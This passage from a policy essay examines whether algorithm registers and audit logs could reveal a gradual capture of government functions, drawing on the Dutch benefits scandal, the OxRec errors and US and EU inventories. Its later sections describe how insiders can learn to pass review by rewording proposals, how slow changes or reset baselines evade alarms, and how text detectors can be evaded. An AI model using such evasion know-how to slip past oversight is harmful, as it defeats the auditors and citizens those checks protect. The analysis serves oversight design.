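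Others could have acted sooner. For years, until October 2019, the highest administrative court upheld a reading of the law under which a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. That year the data protection authority found that the office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including in a model that scored applications for risk.

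An honest register entry for that model might have exposed part of the problem earlier, because a discrimination lawyer who saw nationality among the inputs would have known what to ask. But the Dutch template has only a free-text field for data, so officials could have written "information from the application". They might also have left other fields blank, as the tax office did with the impact assessment field in the Algorithm Register entry *Workflow control employee data*.

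Even a complete entry would have left out much of what caused the harm. Law and policy, not the risk model, required families to repay everything. The blacklist was a list of people, so a register of algorithms would probably not have included it.

Logs would have been more useful, provided they linked each applicant's data and risk score to what staff did next. An auditor could then have compared how often the office selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants for checks and stopped their benefits, without waiting for families to find a lawyer. Of the records that did exist, Palmen's memo came closest to exposing the injustice. It was accurate and reached people who could have acted, but nobody outside the tax office knew about it.

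### Has a register entry ever led to a correction?

The audits, inspections and news reports on the Dutch, British and US registers document no case in which someone found a fault in an algorithm by reading its entry and got the agency to fix it. Some cases may well exist, because this finding does not come from a systematic search and an agency that fixed a fault after a reader's email might leave no public trace. Agencies have corrected entries after questions from the press, but correcting an entry does not necessarily change the system.

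The Dutch probation service's OxRec tool had faults that a register entry was unlikely to reveal. The tool uses 13 questions to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend, and staff use it in some 44,000 cases a year, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined it in 2025 for *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* and found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published model's 0.571. Inspectors established from the code, the design document and the version history that the errors dated from the tool's introduction in 2018.

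Using a simulation, the inspectorate estimated that about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category for general reoffending, usually a higher one, without these errors and other flaws in how the service applied the model. The simulation covered every possible combination of answers, so the share among real suspects may differ.

Publishing the model did not prevent any of this. The inspectorate considered the service open about its use of such tools, and the formula was available to anyone, but the errors were in the software. A defence lawyer with a client's 13 answers could have recalculated the score and compared it with the result in an appendix to the report that the client, prosecutor and judge receive, but would have needed some reason to distrust the arithmetic. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck had warned of a different problem, that OxRec might lead to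 ethnic profiling. The service decided there was no discrimination and took no measures.

OxRec was not in the national register when the inspectors investigated it. The inspectors shared their first findings with the probation service's leaders in July 2025, and the service's three organisations published register entries that December. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* describes the weights as scientifically based, but does not mention that the formulas had been the wrong way round for seven years. It also promises "meaningful human intervention" in every case. The inspectorate was less confident of this, partly because staff had heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

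The inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not fix it quickly, but noted the service's warning that a halt would seriously disrupt the service's work. An agency's dependence on a tool can make overseers reluctant to stop it, even when they have found serious faults. The service eventually paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The next day, the MP Struijs asked in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026) how long the government had known about the problems and why nobody had stopped the tool earlier.

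In the ministry's letter to parliament, the state secretary expressed regret but said nobody could now establish whether the errors had changed probation workers' advice, because the workers' reasoning could not be reconstructed. If each worker had logged their own estimate before seeing OxRec's score, auditors could at least have counted how often workers changed their minds after seeing it.

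## Testing the records against a gradual capture

OxRec's errors lasted seven years even though nobody was trying to hide them. A group slowly taking control of a government function would hide what it was doing, or at least make each step look routine. Whether registers and audit trails would expose such a group depends on what they record, who reads them and what the group can keep out of them.

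### The record each sign would leave

The table sets the five signs of gradual capture against the Dutch register, the UK standard, the EU AI Act and the US inventory.

| Sign | Record that would show it | Does any of the four require it? | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who could refuse give way to software | The share of decisions completed without a human, every quarter | No. Dutch and UK entries describe the human role in words. The US form no longer asks whether AI can act alone | Everyone can read the description. Only the department, its supplier and inspectors could calculate the share |
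| Control over a system's instructions narrows to a few people | A log of every change to a rule or threshold, with the name of the person who approved it | No. UK records give an accountable official's job title. The AI Act's logging rule can leave out planned changes to a threshold | The department and its supplier, and a regulator if the log exists |
| Systems gain new data and purposes | Dated versions of the data and purpose fields | Partly. All four cover data and purpose, but the UK and EU rules do not require old wording to stay public | Everyone, unless the system is exempt |
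| Human review and appeals fall away | How often staff overrule the tool, minutes spent per case, appeals lodged and upheld | Partly. US agencies must report on appeals and staff training for high-impact uses. None of the four requires the rates | Everyone can see whether an appeal exists. Inspectors could calculate the rates from good logs |
| Decisions fall unequally on opponents | The outcome of every case, matched with a list of opponents | No | Each person sees one decision. Only an inspector with outside data could see the pattern |

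An ordinary reader could follow only new data and new purposes from year to year, and only if somebody kept the old entries. The other signs of capture would appear mainly in logs, and none of the four instruments requires the most useful logs for a benefits tool.

US agencies have also fallen short of what the fields on human review call for. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established training for a tool's operators in only 18.1% of high-impact uses. The Department of Justice described training as in progress for all of its high-impact uses, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank for all of its own. Agencies classified as high-impact fewer than half of the tools that rank or flag cases, so these questions do not apply to the rest, even though those tools influence whom staff examine first. After the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, Veterans Affairs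 completed its answers for most uses and moved the others into categories that did not require them.

Unequal treatment of opponents would be the most damning evidence and is the hardest to get. Income Check, the invented welfare tool, doesn't record union membership, and it shouldn't, because the department could use that information to pick targets. An auditor could ask the union for the case numbers of members who agreed to take part. If 400 members had applied for support and the tool had referred 60 of them for investigation, compared with 5% of other applicants, the auditor could ask the department to explain the 40 referrals beyond the roughly 20 expected at that rate.

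### Twenty steps and the chance of noticing one

How likely is it that someone outside the department would notice anything? The following calculation is an illustration, and most of its numbers are guesses. Suppose the group takes n steps, each of which changes one system. An outsider notices a step only if the system is in the register, the entry accurately reflects the change, somebody reads it and that person understands what it means. The chance of noticing any one step is therefore

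p = coverage × accuracy × chance of being read × chance of being understood

Each factor after the first is the chance given that the earlier conditions hold. If the steps are independent of each other, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to 20 steps. The low coverage figure is the share of government AI systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit found in the Dutch register in 2024.

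| Case | Coverage | Accuracy | Read | Understood | p | Chance of noticing at least one of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak records, few readers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 3% |
| Better readers only | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00625 | 12% |
| Better coverage only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 42% |
| Good records, good readers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2025 | 99% |

Because the factors multiply, one very low factor keeps the product low. With these numbers, raising coverage helps most because it is the lowest factor. Even then, a group would have more than a 50% chance of completing all 20 steps unnoticed.

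The 99% chance of noticing at least one step is less reassuring than it looks, because a single change at a single agency is weak evidence of capture. An outsider would need to notice several changes and connect them. With good records and good readers, the chance of noticing at least three of the 20 steps is about 80%. With weak records and few readers, it is about four in a million. Even when three steps are noticed, connecting them requires that the same person notices all three or that the people who notice them compare notes.

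#### Why the steps are not independent

The formula also assumes that missing one step does not make outsiders more likely to miss the next. That assumption fails badly if the group can choose where to act. Suppose a register covers 90% of systems and the law exempts the other 10%. If the group takes all 20 of its steps inside the exempt 10%, coverage and p are both zero, and outsiders have no chance of noticing any step, however well the register covers other systems. If there is an even chance that the group will work this way, the overall chance of noticing at least one step falls from 99% to about 49%.

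A single event can also leave every entry unread. In the best case above, each step has an independent 50% chance of being read. Suppose instead that one journalist reads the whole register, and that there is a 50% chance her newspaper will cut her post before the first step. Each step still has a 50% chance of being read, but if the post is cut, nobody reads any of the entries. The overall chance of noticing at least one step is therefore about 50%.

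Dependence can also work in the public's favour. A journalist who has found one suspicious change will look harder at the same department and is more likely to notice its next step. This could help a great deal in getting from one observation to three, but it begins only after the first discovery.

### A slow rise that a quarterly alarm misses

An oversight body with access to figures from the logs could watch for a trend instead of relying on someone to spot a changed entry. In this second illustration, Income Check initially decides 10% of cases without a human, and the share rises by two percentage points every quarter.

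An obvious alarm rule would flag any quarter in which the share of cases the tool decides alone rises by five points or more. It would miss this capture, because the share never rises by more than two points in a quarter. After ten years that share would reach 90%, and every quarterly report would have looked normal.

A running sum catches the same rise within a year. Each quarter, the auditor subtracts 11 from the current share (the starting level of 10, plus 1 to allow for ordinary fluctuation) and adds the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, the auditor resets it to zero. If it exceeds 10, the auditor flags the rise.

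| Quarter | Share decided without a human | Share − 10 − 1 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 14% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 16% | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 18% | 7 | 16, alarm |

The method works because it keeps each small excess over the starting level in a running total, so a group cannot avoid detection simply by moving slowly. If the share rose by only half a point a quarter, the alarm would sound in the eighth quarter, when the tool was deciding 14% of cases alone. Moving four times more slowly would delay the alarm by a year, but the group would have achieved less automation by then.

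The starting level has to stay fixed, however. If the department persuaded the auditor to reset it every January to the previous year's closing figure and restart the sum, a rise of one point a quarter would produce totals of 0, 1, 3 and 6 each year and never set off the alarm. With the original starting level, the alarm would go off in the sixth quarter.

The question must also stay the same from year to year. In 2024, the annual US inventory asked only for a yes or no on whether a system could act without a human. OMB then dropped the question, so a running sum could not continue past its first reading. A change in how officials understand a question can cause a similar problem. Das and colleagues found that 52 uses at the Department of the Interior switched from yes to no between 2024 and 2025 on whether they needed formal security approval. The researchers could not tell whether the department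 had a new process or had interpreted the question differently. An alarm based on those answers would have gone off immediately, and it might have been a false alarm.

A department could also redefine what it measures. If a caseworker's click on "accept" counts as a human decision, Income Check's share of decisions made without a human would be zero from the first day, even if caseworkers approved everything within seconds. The auditor would learn more by applying the same calculation to how often caseworkers overrule the tool and how long they keep a case open.

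An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent explanation. For example, the council may have voted to automate simple claims, and the auditor would then find a dated decision with reasons. The method is most useful when no such decision exists.

### Learning to pass the checks

Both illustrations treat the group as passive, but people inside a government can study its controls. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) formally models what happens when one government builds a system for checking AI decisions and a less democratic successor inherits it. Reviewers flag some proposed actions, and the rest pass. Because the law leaves many cases contested, a successor can submit a proposal, see whether it passes, revise the wording and try again.

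Peterson's formula for the successor's chance of success has the same form as the formula for noticing a step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 2% chance of passing review while serving the group's purpose, and that half of those that pass survive legal challenge long enough to matter. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success. If the group makes ten attempts at each of 20 points in the administration, or 200 in total, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If a rule limited the group to two attempts at each point, the chance would fall to about 33%.

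Peterson also assumes independence and explains why this assumption may understate the danger. Agencies often share software, training data and review procedures, so a tactic that works at one agency may work at others, and their reviewers may all miss it because they share the same blind spots.

In Peterson's model, the first rounds of standardisation deter open abuse because they make violations visible. Later rounds deter less but keep making the checks more predictable for insiders, and at some point further standardisation can raise the total risk. Peterson separates two effects that reforms usually combine. The risk falls when records help overseers, and it rises when approval criteria are uniform and insiders can learn them. This result is theoretical, and Peterson does not test its predictions about real governments. The Department of Justice did justify 32 classifications with one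 sentence, which shows how readily an acceptable formula spreads through an agency, though nothing suggests a sinister motive there.

If the theory is right, auditors should want to see the failed attempts as well as the approved version. Peterson expects internal records of such probing to show proposals repeatedly reworded around the approval criteria, and actions split up or conveniently ordered. Suppose the mayor's advisers propose that Income Check refer everyone who works for the city's bus company, where the opposing union is strong. The legal review flags this and their second attempt, "transport workers", but passes their third, "applicants with irregular shifts". A log of all three drafts would come close to revealing the intention, which the bland approved criterion alone would hide.

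### What a required declaration adds

Records can help even when nobody reads them at the time. Where the law requires registration, a caseworker who finds that a secret scoring tool is missing from the register can prove a breach with a screenshot, without having to show that the tool has harmed anyone.

A false entry can be almost as useful as an accurate one. If the department has declared that a caseworker decides every case, a whistleblower with a month of logs can check the declaration against them, and a judge can ask the official who signed it to explain any discrepancy. The official would also find it harder to claim ignorance after signing it. A group that wanted to avoid this would have to describe its tool honestly, keep it out of the register illegally or win an exemption, and each option carries some risk of exposure.

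Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a broader case for records, arguing that AI could make government easier to inspect than it is now. Courts and legislators have long struggled to understand expert agencies, Caputo argues, and the law responded with procedures that piled up until they too became hard to understand. AI could make comprehension easier by translating technical files and pointing out the assumptions behind a decision. In the calculation above, this would raise both the chance that somebody reads an entry and the chance that they understand it, which are now low because they depend on a few busy people.

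Caputo proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on every AI system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Another rule would specify when an update to a system counts as amending the rule the system applies, and so needs its own legal process. That would address one of the largest gaps in the table. If the advisers lowered Income Check's threshold so that the tool referred far more people, they might have to follow a formal procedure instead of editing a setting. Courts would also check whether agencies had audited their systems to a set standard. These are proposals for US law, and their effect would depend heavily on how judges defined a material change.

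### Who writes the records, and whom they leave out

The strongest reason to doubt the records is that the body being monitored writes almost everything in them and usually holds the logs. A required declaration deters officials who fear a court or an auditor, but a group that had already placed its allies in the courts and audit offices would have much less to fear.

Recent changes in the United States have made the people who write and check such records less independent. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The same year, as Caputo notes, the administration created a class of career posts whose holders it can dismiss at will. An official in such a post now takes a greater personal risk by refusing to sign a misleading inventory entry. Caputo also sees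 a benefit in concentrating authority in the president, which makes it clearer whom the public should blame. Blame can restrain a president who faces a fair election, but it does little to reveal what is happening inside an agency.

The records also describe systems but leave out most of the people who control them. Caputo distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. Registers give readers some help in understanding the reasons but very little in identifying who is responsible, so an entry can stay accurate even when control of the system passes to someone else.

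The most coercive functions are largely exempt. The US inventory does not cover the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies or national security uses, and the EU and UK rules also have exclusions. A group attempting capture would most want to control these functions, and the calculation above shows that exempting them lowers the chance of noticing anything.

Outsiders can also look for signs of AI use in the documents a government publishes. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran more than 3,000 public documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. All ten sources scored near zero in 2021. By 2026, four showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. In *Military Review*, a US Army journal, the detector flagged an average of 10% of each document that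 year, although the Defense Department is exempt from the federal inventory of AI uses. The detector found no sign of AI in the White House science office's releases.

The method needs no cooperation from the government, so it is a useful complement to a register. But writers can evade such detectors, and grants from Pangram helped fund the work. More importantly, outsiders can't learn who controls a surveillance tool from an essay that an officer drafted with AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend using changes in the scores only to decide where to look more closely.

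### Forethought's proposals for government AI

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses on the functions that registers leave out: the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. For the United States, it proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic flags to oversight bodies, more capacity for GAO to audit national security systems, and reforms that would let whistleblowers in those fields speak to Congress.

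#### Logs as federal records

Forethought wants the law to treat the logs as federal records. US agencies may destroy federal records only under schedules that the National Archives approves, so they would find it much harder to delete an inconvenient log after six months. Deleting a log without authorisation would also breach the law, just as leaving a system off the register does where registration is mandatory.

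The logs could still be incomplete under this status. An official with the power to switch off logging could leave no record to preserve, so the proposal would also need tamper-evident storage and an independent count of decisions. Classified logs would remain closed to the public, so the value of the status would depend on a court, a committee or an auditor with clearance to read them.

Forethought warns that the companies that supply the AI are poorly placed to police governments, partly because contracts "often require zero data retention". An agency has good reasons not to let a vendor keep intelligence files or claimants' incomes, but such a clause means that the agency under suspicion may hold the only full log. Vendors may also prefer not to keep logs. Forethought's earlier report on AI-enabled coups points out that courts can order companies to hand them over, which exposes the companies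 to legal risk.

A contract could avoid much of this conflict by barring the vendor from keeping any content while requiring it to keep a count of requests and a hash of each one. The vendor would learn nothing new about the claimants. An auditor could still check whether the agency had deleted or altered part of its log, provided the vendor was independent of the group.

#### Are AI systems easier to audit than people?

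Forethought argues that auditors could in theory check AI systems far more easily than they could check people, because the systems "think out loud" and leave a trail that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. This is clearly right in some respects. An auditor can't rerun a caseworker's decision with one fact changed, but could submit the same application to Income Check twice, changing only the address from a district that supports the mayor to one that does not, and compare the results. A monitoring system could also read every log line, while a human inspector can only sample them.

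The advantage depends on conditions that a captured agency could remove. To repeat a decision, the auditor needs the exact software version, its settings and the original input. A language model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, and a simple rule engine like Income Check produces no written reasoning. An auditor could also examine every decision the tool made without seeing the conversation in which the advisers agreed on its instructions.

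This comparison leaves out people's ability to come forward. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the clearest internal account of the injustice was a memo by a legal adviser who objected. Peterson counts leaks, rivalries and refusals among the things that disrupt attempts to bend a bureaucracy, and expects AI-run procedures to be less vulnerable to a single dissenter. Replacing caseworkers with software may therefore give auditors better records of each decision but remove people who might have told them where to look.

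#### Automatic flags

Forethought would like suspicious AI behaviour to trigger automatic flags, ideally to congressional committees or a body like the FISA courts, which review US surveillance requests in secret. In an earlier report, it also suggested that AI systems should themselves alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

That could stop a crude attempt, but someone carrying out a gradual capture would ask the software to lower a threshold, add a dataset or draft a shorter appeals notice, and would not need to ask for help with a coup. The earlier report notes that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, and recommends reviewing logs afterwards as well as monitoring them live. A running sum like the one above would be a simple version of that review.

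Overseers could use the flags only if there were few enough to investigate. If 1% of the 3,611 uses in the US inventory set off a false alarm each quarter, overseers would receive about 36, which a small team could handle. But if one in a thousand decisions were wrongly flagged in a system that made a million a day, that system alone would produce a thousand false flags a day, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. Flags about trends in a whole system therefore seem more promising than flags about individual decisions. The oversight body should also set the thresholds, because an agency that set its own could keep them just above its current figures.

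#### Auditors and whistleblowers

Giving GAO more money and clearance would address the weakest part of the current system, the shortage of independent people who can read the records. GAO works for Congress, so the president's stronger control over executive agencies does not extend to it. GAO can only recommend changes, so Congress has to act on its findings. The earlier report recommends sharing information with legislators from all major parties, which would make it harder for a governing majority to suppress a finding.

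Whistleblower reform would help most with tools that are missing from the public register. If a surveillance tool is exempt from registration, an analyst who sees it used against domestic opponents cannot cite the missing entry as a violation, and may commit a crime by telling a journalist. A protected route to Congress would let the analyst report the abuse legally. This protection will cover fewer people as agencies automate, so it will be most useful if it is in place before the staff who could report abuse have left.

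Forethought considers such reforms achievable because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and can add provisions to them. It also expects Congress to take more interest in oversight when the party opposed to the president controls it. The earlier report acknowledges that a determined leader could later remove many of the safeguards, but argues that some can't be undone without the consent of other powerful people, and that many would-be abusers are opportunists who act only when they meet little resistance. This argument seems fairly strong against gradual capture, which depends on each step being easy. If a group has to repeal a statute before it can delete a log, other people will notice the repeal.

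### Logs as a tool for watching officials

A comprehensive log of government AI use also records what government employees do. Of the 100 practitioners whom Chappidi and colleagues surveyed, 47% said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One described the purpose as "to track in case employees go rogue", and some spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18% saw data reuse as a concern in their record-keeping. Most respondents worked outside government, so the figures may not apply there, but they suggest that managers readily use records meant for checking systems to monitor staff.

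The Income Check log would show that caseworker 0386 overruled the tool in 30% of the cases involving union members, while colleagues did so in 2%. An auditor might see an honest official resisting an abuse, but the mayor's advisers would see whom to transfer. They could transfer such caseworkers one at a time until nobody overruled the tool, and the log would then show staff agreeing with it. Full logging could therefore speed up the loss of human review that it was supposed to reveal.

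This objection should change how a government designs its logs, above all who can connect an entry with a name, but it does not justify having no logs. A department that wants to identify stubborn officials can often do so from gossip and case files, whereas an auditor without logs has very little evidence.

One solution is to treat the people who command a system differently from the people who might refuse it. The log would name everyone who changes a rule, a threshold or a data source, because they exercise power over thousands of cases. Caseworkers would appear under codes, and the audit office would hold the key. Managers would see how often a whole team overruled the tool. Anyone asking to identify an individual would have to give a reason, and the log would record the request. Chappidi and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which organisations adopt policies to stop records about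 employees from becoming surveillance of them.

Such a design would make it harder for managers to deal with a lazy or corrupt caseworker, and in an office with three caseworkers, a code would not hide anyone's identity. Removing personal details can also destroy evidence. Chappidi and colleagues describe a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise, which protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

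The audit office's key is the riskiest part of the arrangement, because if the group took control of the office, it would gain years of evidence about which officials had resisted it. The audit office could reduce that risk by splitting the key with a court, so that neither could identify a caseworker alone, and by destroying the key to older entries once the period for investigations had passed. Later auditors could still see the overrule rates in those entries, but not the names.
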